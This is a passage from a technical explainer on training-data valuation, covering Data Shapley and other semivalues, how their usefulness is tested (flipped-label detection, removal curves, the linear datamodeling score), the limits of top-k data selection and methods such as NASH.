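Suppose the original model makes a good response one quarter as likely as a bad one, and each of two sources triples the odds of the good one. Either source alone gives odds of 3 to 4, so the bad response is still more likely. Together they give odds of 9 to 4, so the good response is more likely. If the utility is 1 when the good response is more likely and 0 otherwise, each source has a Data Shapley value of one half. The choice of semivalue can still matter because the utility is not additive, even though the log-probabilities are.

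The proof assumes that every source has a finite optimum that fixes the relative odds of all responses to all prompts, but real sources cover only some prompts. DPO also has no finite optimum when one response always wins, because widening the gap between responses always lowers its loss, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap. The coalitions also describe tuning on sources in sequence, not on pooled data. Tuning on two identical sources in sequence applies their effect twice, but pooling them gives the same model as one source at the exact optimum.

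Tamine and colleagues tested the approximation with IPO on models from four families: SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5. They divided UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into nine sources by the origin of the prompts. They then tuned models in sequence on three, six or nine sources and compared the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses with the formula's prediction. The average difference was never more than twice the difference between two ordinary runs with different random seeds. Changing the order of the sources had effects within the same limit.

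Valuing the nine sources took nine tuning runs instead of 511. For every coalition, the researchers calculated scores, selected the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed list, and rated it with three reward models, which are programs trained to predict human preferences. The sources' values were broadly consistent across the three models, and several were near zero. For Qwen2.5, the values of two collections of conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, differed clearly from the others mainly when the responses were rated with UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as UltraFeedback.

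The method can only score complete responses that already exist. Generating a new response would require the probability of each next token, which the formula gives only by summing the probabilities of every possible continuation. The values therefore measure how much each source helps a model choose from a list of responses, which may differ from how much it improves the text the model writes.

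## What contribution can mean and how the values are tested

Even an exact calculation can measure something other than what its user wants to know. An example's "contribution" can mean any of four things, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

### Four meanings of contribution

A contribution can be

- the performance lost if one removes this example alone
- the average effect of adding the example to many different subsets
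- a number that predicts how a given subset will perform, when one adds up the numbers of its members
- a fair share of the credit for the full model's performance.

In the three-example game these come out as follows:

| Meaning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing this example alone (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average effect over all subsets (Data Banzhaf) | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
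| Best prediction for subsets of two examples | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fair share of credit (Data Shapley) | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.133 |

The prediction row comes from the three pairs. A and B together score 0.6, and either of them with C scores 0.7, so 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C add up to the right score for every pair. These numbers rank C first. For subsets of one example, the best numbers are the scores each example gets alone, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which rank C last. The numbers that predict best therefore depend on the subset size.

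The average effect and the fair share give the same ranking here, and the Data Shapley formula can be used for either. Anyone with enough computing power can check an average effect by retraining models, but retraining cannot settle whether 0.283 is A's fair share, because that depends on the axioms and the choice of game. Experiments can test claims about removal, average effects and prediction, but not claims about fairness.

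### Finding flipped labels

Researchers can rarely compare estimated values with exact ones. Ghorbani and Zou did so for synthetic data sets of 4 to 14 points, where their truncated estimates had correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. For larger data sets, researchers test whether the values are useful for a task with a visible result.

The most common such task is finding labels that the researchers flipped themselves, so that they know which ones are wrong. But this tests only the bottom of the ranking, and a score can do well without measuring contribution. A program that flags every example whose label differs from those of its nearest neighbours might also find most of the errors.

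### Removing and adding examples in order of value

A second kind of test, which Kwon and Zou also used, removes or adds examples in order of value and retrains after each step. Accuracy should fall quickly if the highest-valued examples are removed first, and hold steady or rise if the lowest-valued ones are removed first.

The result can depend on how far the curve runs. The table shows the utility in the three-example game after one and two removals.

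| Values | Highest removed first | Lowest removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 0.7, then 0.2 | 0.6, then 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.7, then 0.2 |

After one removal, leave-one-out looks better in both directions, because it measures the effect of a single removal. After two removals, Data Shapley does. The values stay fixed while the training set changes, so removing A does not update the value of B, even though B is now the only copy. These curves also test only the order of the examples, not the size of their values.

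### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score tests prediction directly. *TRAK* (2023), the paper that introduced it, also proposed a fast gradient-based attribution method. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train on each subset several times with different random seeds, and average the model's output on one test example.
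3. Predict each subset's output by adding up the values of its members.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the averages, then repeat for other test examples and take the mean.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 test examples. With five seeds per subset, this requires 500 training runs. That takes a lot of compute, but the same trained models can be reused to test any number of attribution methods.

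On the pairs in the three-example game, Data Shapley's values predict 0.567 for A with B and 0.417 for each pair with C. This reverses the true order and gives a correlation of −1, the worst possible score. Leave-one-out gets a correlation of 1. It correctly orders subsets that lack one example for any utility function, because the utility of such a subset is the full set's utility minus the missing example's leave-one-out value. On subsets of one example, Data Shapley gets a correlation of 1 and leave-one-out gets −1. Subset size may matter less in practice, since *TRAK* scores did well or badly on largely the same test examples whether the subsets held half or three-quarters of the data.

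Data Banzhaf is the natural semivalue for predicting the utility of random halves of a large data set, because it gives the best additive fit over all subsets, and most subsets contain about half the data. A good score on random halves is therefore not evidence that the same values would predict the utility of small subsets well.

A poor score does not prove that the values are wrong either. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. A model succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value is 1/4, so every pair of groups sums to 1/2, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The values are exactly right as average effects, but they can't distinguish the pairs that succeed from those that fail. The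 score is undefined because all the predictions are equal.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar loss in experiments with eight groups of training data, on a reasoning task that they built to have strong interactions. They fitted datamodels to the scores of some subsets and then computed Shapley values from each datamodel. The predictions of one nonlinear datamodel had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the scores of retrained models, but the sums of its Shapley values had a correlation of only 0.386. For a linear datamodel, which has no interactions, both correlations were 0.341.

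### The original Data Shapley experiments

Ghorbani and Zou first looked for flipped labels in three training sets, computing the values on a separate set of 1,000 examples in each case.

| Training examples | Flipped labels | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 emails, spam or not | 600 | Naive Bayes |
| 1,000 photographs of five kinds of flower | 100 | Logistic regression on features from a trained network |
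| 1,000 images of T-shirts, tops and shirts | 100 | Small neural network |

They inspected the examples from the lowest value upward. Data Shapley found the errors with the fewest inspections on all three sets. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers but was about as slow as random inspection for the emails and the clothes.

Next they took 500 images of dogs and 500 of fish and added random noise to the pixels of 100 of them. They repeated this ten times at each noise level, with a different 100 images each time. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of the noisy images was relative to the clean ones. This shows that the values respond to image quality, but because it compares averages, it doesn't show how reliably someone could use them to pick out a single bad image.

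The third experiment used records from UK Biobank, a large collection of British health data, to predict whether a person would later have breast or skin cancer. For each cancer, Ghorbani and Zou trained a logistic regression on 1,000 patients, half of whom developed the disease. On held-out patients, the models were right 68.7% of the time for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing patients from the training data in order from most to least valuable lowered accuracy sharply, while starting with the least valuable raised it.

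In the skin cancer result, the model is only 6.4 percentage points better than guessing, so the average patient's Data Shapley value is about 0.0064 points. One more correct answer on a test set of 1,000 patients raises accuracy by 0.1 points, about sixteen times as much. The curves can still be informative, because they show the combined effect of many patients and the highest values are well above the average.

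Ghorbani and Zou then imagined a hospital that could recruit from 2,000 new patients, each at a cost. They trained a random forest on the original patients to predict a patient's Data Shapley value from the patient's record and diagnosis, then added the new patients in order of predicted value, highest first. Accuracy rose faster than when they added patients at random or ranked them by predicted leave-one-out value. Adding the patients with the lowest predicted values could lower accuracy. In one respect this is stronger evidence than the removal curves, because the original patients' values can help rank new patients only if those values reflect something general about patients.

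Of the 22 health centres in the study, Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, which the researchers attributed to age. In the whole training population, patients who developed the disease were older than those who did not (p = 0.0000015), but in Nottingham the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). That explanation is uncertain because the training set had only 3,180 patients, or about 145 per centre, and a real age difference can easily fail to reach significance in a group that small.

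The centres' values also depended on the model. Across ten cancers, the rank correlation averaged 0.52 between values from logistic regression and a random forest, and 0.32 between values from logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour model. The second correlation was negative for one cancer.

### OpenDataVal

Jiang and colleagues also used OpenDataVal to compare semivalues with other kinds of methods. They used accuracy on 100 validation examples as the utility. For the removal and addition tests, they measured accuracy on a separate test set, usually of 3,000 examples. They flipped labels and also added random errors to the inputs, and they repeated each test 50 times.

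The table gives their summary of 10 of the 11 methods, each compared with random values. AME estimates an average marginal effect with a regression that sets many small values to zero. LAVA compares the training data with the validation data without training a model. DVRL uses reinforcement learning to learn a weight for each example.

| Method | Flipped labels | Noisy inputs | Highest removed first | Lowest added first |
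|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Beta Shapley (4,1) | better | better | much better | much better |
| KNN values | better | better | much better | much better |
| Data Banzhaf | no better | no better | better | better |
| Leave-one-out | no better | no better | better | better |
| AME | no better | no better | much better | better |
| Subsampled influence | no better | no better | better | better |
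| Out-of-bag values | much better | better | no better | much better |
| LAVA | no better | much better | better | better |
| DVRL | better | no better | better | much better |

The row for Data-OOB, which computes out-of-bag values, is the most instructive. The method trains 1,000 models, each on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. An example's value is the share of the models trained without it that predict its label correctly. This measures how well the label fits the rest of the data, not how much the example adds to performance. The method needs no validation data. On one physics data set with 20% of its labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65 for finding the flipped labels, compared with 0.53 for KNN values and 0.29 for random values.

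Yet removing the examples with the highest out-of-bag values often lowered accuracy less than removing examples at random. This is probably because a model doesn't need an example whose label it already predicts correctly without training on it. In the three-example game, any model trained on B would predict A's label, so A would have a high out-of-bag value even though removing it would not make the model worse. A method can therefore be the best at finding wrong labels without measuring contribution in any of the four senses.

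The four tests are also not fully independent, because 20% of the labels were wrong in the removal and addition tests. A method that gives mislabeled examples the lowest values has an advantage when the lowest-valued examples are added first, which is consistent with Data-OOB's strong result in that test.

The benchmark provides little evidence about influence functions in the usual sense. Jiang and colleagues list their version as a gradient method, but its formula compares the average scores of models trained with and without each example, using random subsets of 700 of the 1,000 training examples. This makes it more like a semivalue that favours large coalitions.

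The small validation set also causes a problem for every method based on marginal contributions. With 100 validation examples, the utility moves in steps of one percentage point. Adding one example to a coalition of several hundred often leaves the utility unchanged, and when the utility does change, it changes by far more than the example's average effect.

### Later comparisons

Which method performs best depends heavily on whether low-valued or high-valued examples are removed first. When *2D-OOB* (2024) removed the lowest-valued examples first on 12 data sets, Data-OOB and a variant of it kept accuracy higher than Data Shapley, Data Banzhaf and KNN values did. Brajovic and colleagues describe the same pattern across the literature, with out-of-bag methods doing better when low-valued examples are removed and Shapley-based methods doing better when high-valued ones are. They note that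 papers report one order or the other without explaining the choice.

Results for the same method also conflict. OpenDataVal rated KNN values among the best for removal, but in *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025), removing the points with the highest KNN values first gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as removing those with the lowest first. Beta Shapley did well there in both orders. *KAIROS* (2025) confirmed OpenDataVal's finding that neither Data-OOB, the best method for detecting flipped labels, nor LAVA, the best for detecting noisy inputs, is good at both tasks.

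More precise estimates do not always help. Brajovic and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 images in order of Data Banzhaf value, lowest first, using estimates from either 1,000 or 10,000 trained models. Both sets of estimates beat random removal until about half the images were gone. After that, the estimates from 10,000 models did much worse than random, while those from 1,000 stayed slightly better. Sampling error cannot explain why the more precise estimates did worse, so the problem must lie in using average effects to choose which images to remove.

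The best evidence comparing Data Shapley with gradient-based influence functions comes from fine-tuning language models. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* selected training data for BERT and Llama-2-7B, estimating Data Shapley with a fast substitute for retraining. On some tasks, Data Shapley beat several baselines that ignore interactions between training examples, including influence functions. The advantage appeared where the training data already varied in quality.

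One can compute semivalues from a fitted datamodel. Heidari and colleagues tried this with 128 scored subsets of a news data set. With a linear datamodel, the median relative error was 17% for Banzhaf values and 36% for Shapley values. The best nonlinear datamodel reduced these only to 16% and 33%. The choice of datamodel mattered much more on a task with stronger interactions, where three of ten training groups had flipped labels. On that task, the typical error in the Shapley values was 0.068 with a linear datamodel and 0.010 with the best nonlinear one.

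### Injected noise as an easy case

Most of the successes above involve errors that the researchers added. A flipped label hurts the model in almost any coalition, so any semivalue estimated precisely enough should rank it low, and the choice of semivalue hardly matters. Ranking ordinary, correctly labelled examples is harder because their effects are smaller and depend more on which other examples are in the coalition.

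*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* tested this by injecting different amounts of label noise into two text data sets. Data Shapley's selections improved as the share of wrong labels grew. On several data sets without injected noise, they were no better than random, for reasons specific to selection. Natural label errors are also harder to find than injected ones. Kwon and Zou's best method scored about half as well on real mistakes as on flipped labels, though the data sets and error rates differed.

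One of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments used natural noise. They collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion from an image search and valued them by how well they trained a model to classify 400 expert-labelled images. They removed the pictures with negative values, gave more weight to those with high values, and retrained. Accuracy on another 400 expert-labelled images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. This is a realistic use, but they compared the result only with training on the original set. A hospital that had the first 400 expert-labelled images could also have trained on them.

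### Which examples draw the curve

A removal curve is misleading if it measures accuracy on the same held-out examples used to compute the values. Suppose a training record happens to help with a few peculiar cases in the validation set. It gets a high value, and removing it lowers accuracy on those cases, even if it doesn't help with new cases. Ghorbani and Zou avoided this in their UK Biobank experiment by using one set of 1,000 patients to compute the values and another 1,000 to draw the curves. OpenDataVal also uses separate sets for these steps.

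Some studies use the same validation data to select training data and to report results. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* selects data to maximise validation accuracy and reports that same accuracy in its main results. This reuse should favour Data Shapley over random selection, so the cases where Data Shapley failed to beat random are more convincing.

### Effects smaller than training noise

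With neural networks, variation between training runs usually hides the effect of removing one example, as the seed experiments showed. The linear datamodeling score partly avoids this problem by changing half the data at once, but training noise still lowers the score.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let λ be the variance in a model's output from training randomness, divided by the variance between subsets. If the true correlation is ρ and researchers average R runs per subset, they will observe a correlation of about

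ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

This formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but rank correlation behaves almost the same way. The table gives the median λ for three tasks and the correlation that perfect predictions would get.

| Data and model | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI question answering, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
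| WikiText-2 text, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 could reflect excellent predictions tested with one run per subset or mediocre predictions tested with many runs. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, although training noise alone should not change which of two methods does better on the same trained models. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. With two runs, they matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score using half to a fifth as many trainings.

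The same figures show why nobody tests single examples this way. Suppose a CIFAR-10 training set has 10,000 images whose effects on one prediction simply add up, and a typical image's effect differs from the average by an amount a. The prediction's standard deviation is then about 50a between random halves and, with λ at 3.43, about 93a between training runs. Detecting an effect of size a at two standard errors would require training about 69,000 models with the image and as many without it.

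## Choosing a training subset by its values

Top-k selection, or training on the k examples with the highest values, is a standard application of Data Shapley, but the results conflict. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites some studies in which Data Shapley selects much better data than random selection does, and others in which it does no better.

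### The assumption that values add up

The aim is to find the subset of k examples with the highest utility. Trying every subset is infeasible, since there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 100 examples from 200. Top-k selection therefore uses the sum of the values in a subset as a proxy for its utility. The k highest-valued examples have the largest sum, and sorting is enough to find them. The method works if subsets with larger sums also have higher utility.

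In the three-example game, the k examples with the highest values are not always the best subset of size k. For k = 2, Data Shapley selects the copies A and B, which score 0.6, while either copy with C scores 0.7. This is worse than choosing a pair at random, which scores 0.667 on average. For k = 1, Data Shapley selects A or B, which is the best choice. Leave-one-out instead fails at k = 1, where it selects C, the worst choice. For k = 2, it selects C and one of the copies, which is the best choice.

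A greedy search finds the best subset of both sizes. At each step it adds the example that raises the utility most, given the examples already chosen, so it takes A and then C. But it has to train new models at every step, about 15,000 in total to choose 100 examples from 200.

### Two games with the same values

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two games in which three clients train a model together. The validation set comes in equal parts from three sources, and the model handles data from a source correctly if it was trained on data from that source. In the first game, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have data from the first two sources, and client 3 has data from the third.

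| Training subset | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Client 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Client 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Clients 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Clients 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Data Shapley value of 1/3 in both games. In the second game, client 1 adds 2/3 to the empty coalition, 1/3 on average to a coalition of one, and nothing to the coalition of the other two, for an average of 1/3. Client 3 always adds 1/3. A buyer who can afford two clients can pick any pair in the first game, but in the second game clients 1 and 2 are a bad choice, and the buyer can't tell this from their values.

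Data Banzhaf also gives every client 1/3 in both games. Some other semivalues give different values in the two games, but that doesn't always lead to a better choice. In the second game, leave-one-out gives 0, 0 and 1/3, so it selects client 3 and one of the others, which is the best pair. Beta(4,1) gives 0.533, 0.533 and 0.333, so it selects clients 1 and 2, the worst pair.

### A limit on any test that uses only the values

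Wang and colleagues generalize this example in a theorem. Suppose someone sees only the Data Shapley values and has to judge whether subset T has a higher utility than subset S. A test is any rule for answering, including one that uses chance. Its true-positive rate is the probability that it answers yes when T is better, and its true-negative rate is the probability that it answers no when T is not better. Both rates are for the least favourable utility function. They prove that the two rates add up to at most 1 for any test, so no test has a higher sum than tossing a coin (1/2 + 1/2) or always answering no (0 + 1).

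The proof shows that for any list of values and any two different subsets, other than the empty and full sets, there are two utility functions with exactly those values, and T is better under only one of them. The test receives the same input in both cases, so it answers yes with the same probability q. Its true-positive rate is therefore at most q and its true-negative rate at most 1 − q.

One can construct such pairs by changing the utilities without changing any example's value. The change adds a fixed amount x to the utility of every subset that contains exactly one member of a chosen group of two or more examples. When examples arrive in random order, the first member of the group to arrive gains x and the second loses x. Each member is equally likely to be first or second, so the changes cancel on average.

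In the three-example game, take A and B as the group and let x be −0.2:

| Training subset | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| A, or B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The Data Shapley values are still 0.283, 0.283 and 0.133, but A and B are now the best pair instead of the worst.

Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to other semivalues, including Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out. The extension requires that a coalition's weight among n − 1 examples equal its weight among n examples plus the weight of that coalition with the extra example added. They overlook an exception in their proof for leave-one-out, whose values always correctly rank two subsets that each omit just one training example.

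### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem takes the worst case over every possible assignment of scores to subsets, including scores no learning algorithm would produce, such as perfect accuracy for odd-sized subsets and zero for even-sized ones. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* objects that real utility functions come from particular data and models, so the negative result need not apply to them.

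This is a reasonable objection to the general theorem, but realistic utility functions can have the same problem. The altered game could come from the same kind of model as the original. Of the ten test questions, two would need A, two B, one C, one either A or B, and one any of A, B, or C. The model would always miss the remaining three questions. Adding data never lowers the score in either game. For the choice between A with B and A with C, these two games alone limit the sum of the two rates to at most 1.

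The theorem does not show how often such cases occur. It rules out a guarantee based on the values alone, but top-k selection could still work well on most data sets.

### When top-k selection finds the best subset

Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which Data Shapley selects the best subset. The first is that the data split clearly into good and bad examples, so that replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility, whatever other examples are present. Every good example then has at least as high a value as every bad one, and if there are k good examples, they form the best subset of size k. This explains why Data Shapley can select well when many labels are wrong. But the guarantee covers only subsets of exactly that size. If 140 of 200 examples are good, it applies to choosing 140 examples but not to choosing the best 50 of those.

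The second condition guarantees the best subset at every size. It requires the utility to be a monotone transform of an additive utility:

u(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), with i running over S

Here each example has a fixed weight wᵢ, and f is an increasing function that may level off, as accuracy often does when data accumulate. If i has a larger weight than j, adding i to any coalition gives at least as high a score as adding j. The values therefore rank the examples in the same order as the weights, and the k examples with the largest weights give the highest utility. The additive first-order values from a single training run meet this condition with a linear f.

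Kernel methods are a less trivial example. They classify a new case by a weighted vote, in which each training example votes for its own label with a strength that depends on its similarity to the new case. For a single validation point, the utility is 1 if the votes for the correct label at least equal the votes against it, and 0 otherwise. An example's weight is then its similarity to that point, made negative if its label differs from the point's correct label.

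However, accuracy is an average over many validation points, and an example has a different weight for each point. An average of such utilities often fails the condition. In the three-example game, each question meets the condition because the model answers correctly if at least one suitable example is present. The total score fails it because A adds more than C when B is absent and less when B is present.

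### Clean data and flipped labels

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on seven public data sets, using 200 training examples and 2,000 validation examples from each. They estimated the Data Shapley values of a logistic regression from 40,000 scored subsets. For each selection size, they also scored 50,000 random subsets and recorded the average and best scores.

On clean data, Data Shapley's selections were slightly better or worse than the average of 50,000 random subsets, and far worse than the best one. When many labels were flipped, its selections matched or beat the best random subset. Results were similar with small neural networks.

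Flipped labels make random selection easier to beat. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a random subset contains about 30% wrong labels, and a method gains a lot just by leaving them out. This gain isn't available when the labels are clean. Estimation error may also contribute to the weak results on clean data, since 40,000 scores cover only about 200 random orders of 200 examples.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a way to predict when top-k selection will work. They made 200 noisy versions of each data set by flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels, and fitted a monotone transform of an additive utility to the scores of each version. They didn't need to train any more models, because they already had the 40,000 scores. The better the fit, the closer Data Shapley's selection came to the best random subset. When the fit was poor, the results varied widely.

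The share of wrong labels may explain part of this relationship, since it affects both the fit and the quality of the selection. Wang and colleagues also caution that the quality of the fit is less reliable for comparing data sets from different fields.

They also prove a bound on how poor the best fit can be. Take a random subset and change each example's membership with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and let r be the correlation between the utilities before and after the change. The error of the best fit, as a share of the utility's variance, is then at most

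(1 − r) / (1 − ρ²)

A utility that changes little when the data change slightly should be easier to approximate, but the bound is too loose to identify a good fit. The bound is smallest for an exactly additive utility, where r equals ρ. The true error is then zero, but the bound is 1/(1 + ρ), which is more than half the variance.

### Curvature and diminishing returns

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, relate the quality of top-k selection to how quickly an example's contribution shrinks as other data are added. They assume that adding data never lowers the utility and that an example never contributes more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. They measure the strength of these diminishing returns by the curvature:

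c = 1 − the smallest value of [u(all) − u(all except i)] / u(i alone), over all examples i

The curvature c is 0 for an additive utility and 1 if some example adds nothing to the full set. For any semivalue, the k highest-valued examples have a utility of at least (1 − c)² times that of the best subset of size k.

The proof compares every example with its score alone. Each of its marginal contributions lies between 1 − c times that score and the whole score, and so does its semivalue. Writing "top" for the selected subset and "best" for the best one,

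u(top) ≥ (1−c) · Σ u(i alone) over top ≥ (1−c) · Σ φᵢ over top ≥ (1−c) · Σ φᵢ over best ≥ (1−c)² · Σ u(i alone) over best ≥ (1−c)² · u(best)

The guarantee is 81% of the best utility for c = 0.1, 25% for c = 0.5 and 1% for c = 0.9. In the three-example game, A adds nothing to the other two examples, so c is 1 and the guarantee is zero, but the pair Data Shapley selects has a utility of 0.6, compared with 0.7 for the best pair. In the altered game, c is 0.5, so the guarantee is 25%, and Data Shapley selects the best pair.

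A single redundant example makes the curvature 1, however large the data set, so the guarantee will often be empty in practice. Chi and colleagues describe it as a worst-case result, more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success. It gives no reason to prefer averaging over larger coalitions, because the same steps give a better guarantee, 1 − c, for ranking examples by the score each gets on its own. The guarantee also assumes that adding data never hurts, which excludes wrong labels, the case in which Data Shapley selects best.

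To measure how much selection could improve, Chi and colleagues also looked for the order of adding examples that gives the highest average accuracy over all subset sizes. In the three-example game, the order A, C, B averages 0.667, while Data Shapley's order A, B, C averages 0.633. An exact search requires the score of every subset, so it is possible only for very small sets. On eight data sets, the best existing method fell short of the optimal order by 8% to 24%. That method was Data Shapley on three data sets, Beta Shapley on two and random order on one.

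In another experiment, Chi and colleagues made examples more interchangeable by moving each one's features towards the average of its neighbours in the same class. The mean accuracy of Data Shapley's selections fell from 0.738 to 0.595, and Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf fell to similar levels. This agrees with the theory, but they did not measure the curvature. Averaging the features also removes information, which could lower accuracy for any selection of examples.

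As an alternative, they connect each training example to the validation points that have the same label and lie within a certain distance. They then choose examples greedily to cover as many validation points as possible. An example whose points are already covered adds nothing, so the method avoids copies. With 500 selected examples, its accuracy averaged 0.828 over the eight data sets, against 0.820 for Data Shapley. The advantage was larger for smaller selections. They also selected 10,000 of 200,000 instructions for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A version of the method averaged 63.9% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for random selection.

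### NASH: separate values for each validation point

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (ICML 2026) keeps Data Shapley but changes how the values are used to select data. Two examples can have the same overall value whether they help with the same validation points or different ones, and the overall value doesn't distinguish these cases. The proposed method, NASH, therefore gives each training example a separate value for every validation point. This needs no extra training runs, because each trained model already makes a prediction for every point.

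Averaging the separate values would only give the ordinary Data Shapley values again, so NASH combines them differently:

1. For each validation point, add up the selected examples' values for that point.
2. Put each sum x through the function −exp(−λx), which rises steeply at first and then levels off.
3. Add the results over all validation points.
4. Build the subset greedily, each time adding the example that raises this total most.

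In the three-example game, A and B share the credit for five questions, all three examples share the credit for a sixth, and C alone gets credit for a seventh. With λ = 4, NASH selects A first. Adding B would raise the sums for the five questions from 1/2 to 1, where the curve is fairly flat. Adding C would raise the sum for the seventh question from 0 to 1, where the curve is steep, so NASH adds C and finds the best pair. If λ is below about 2.8, the curve is too straight and NASH adds B instead.

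The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example never corrects the prediction for a validation point in one coalition and spoils it in another. Under this assumption, the paper argues that the sum of a random subset's values predicts well whether the subset gets the point right. If the sum is above some threshold, the prediction is correct with high probability. In the three-example game, the thresholds for the three kinds of question are 1/2, 1/3 and 1, and they separate right predictions from wrong ones without error. Finding the threshold for every validation point in practice would require training many models, so NASH uses the smooth curve instead.

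To check the assumption, the researchers sampled 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of a training and a validation example on one data set. For every training example, at most 0.16% of the contributions violated it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding one example usually leaves a prediction unchanged, and such cases cannot violate the assumption. The violation rate among contributions that did change a prediction would be more informative. Also, the theoretical result covers only random subsets, while a greedy search picks unusual ones. The proof assumes that examples appear in the subset independently of each other, even given whether the prediction is right, which is not true in general.

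In the main experiments, which covered three data sets with logistic regression and three with fine-tuned language models, NASH had higher accuracy than both random selection and Data Shapley at every selection size. The paper calls the gains substantial but shows them as curves, without a table of accuracies. NASH also remained more accurate when up to 30% of the labels were flipped. It improved selection with other semivalues too, although selection remained poor with those that favour large coalitions. The greedy step took about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 of 20,000 examples using 5,000 validation points.

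NASH fits its chosen subset to the individual validation points more closely than Data Shapley does. The reported accuracies are measured on those same points, so some of NASH's lead might disappear on new data.

### What all semivalues together cannot detect

A user who doubts one semivalue could calculate several, but even all semivalues together do not always identify the utility function. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (July 2026) works out exactly what can be learned from them. It describes a utility function by the synergy of each group, which is the group's utility minus the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it. In the three-example game, the synergy is −0.6 for A and B, and −0.1 for each of the other pairs.

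For each example and group size, all the semivalues together determine only the total synergy of the groups of that size containing the example. For pairs, the totals are −0.7 for A, −0.7 for B and −0.2 for C. Three totals are enough to work out the synergies of three pairs, so with three examples every synergy can be recovered. Four examples form six pairs but have only four pair totals, so different sets of synergies can give the same totals.

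Copied data can produce such a case with four examples, W, X, Y and Z. In the first game, W is a copy of X, and Y is a copy of Z. In the second, W is a copy of Y, and X is a copy of Z.

| Training subset | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Any one example | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| W and X, or Y and Z | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| W and Y, or X and Z | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| W and Z, or X and Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Any three, or all four | 0.8 | 0.8 |

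In both games, each example is a copy of exactly one other. Any given semivalue therefore gives all four examples the same value, and that value is the same in both games. But W and Y are one of the best pairs in the first game and one of the worst in the second, so even knowing every semivalue exactly is not enough to tell whether they are a good pair to choose.

*What Semivalues Cannot See* also measures the share of a game's sum of squared utilities that semivalues can detect. For classic ten-player problems in game theory, such as dividing the costs of an airport, the share is between 0.90 and 1. For random utilities it is 0.089. The analysis suggests that semivalues miss much of the game in some applications, including data markets, but the paper does not measure the share for a data market.

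Machine-learning utilities may well have a high share, because performance depends strongly on the amount of data and semivalues fully detect any utility that depends only on subset size. But a high share doesn't guarantee good selection, because top-k selection compares subsets of the same size. In the game with two pairs of copies, the share is 0.97, yet the semivalues don't help choose a pair.

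We can recover the missing information by also measuring how pairs and larger groups of examples interact. Pairs are enough for four examples, but recovering everything for n examples requires groups of up to n/2, and 1,000 examples already form 499,500 pairs. Separate values for each validation point take less computation and are enough to identify the copies here. In the first game, W and X have positive values for the same four questions, and Y and Z have positive values for four others, so NASH selects one example from each pair of copies.

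## Dependence on the performance measure and on the other data

Even exact values depend on the utility function and the data set, and there are often several reasonable choices for each. A company can score the same classifier in different ways, and each buyer of a record combines it with different data.

### Accuracy against F1

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, measured how much the ranking of training examples changes with the metric. They took 100 training and 50 test examples from each of eight two-class data sets and used logistic regression. They valued each training example once by the model's accuracy and once by its F1 score, which ignores negative cases that the model identifies correctly. They used the same random orders for both sets of values, so any disagreement could not come from sampling differences.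 The table shows the Kendall correlation between the two rankings.

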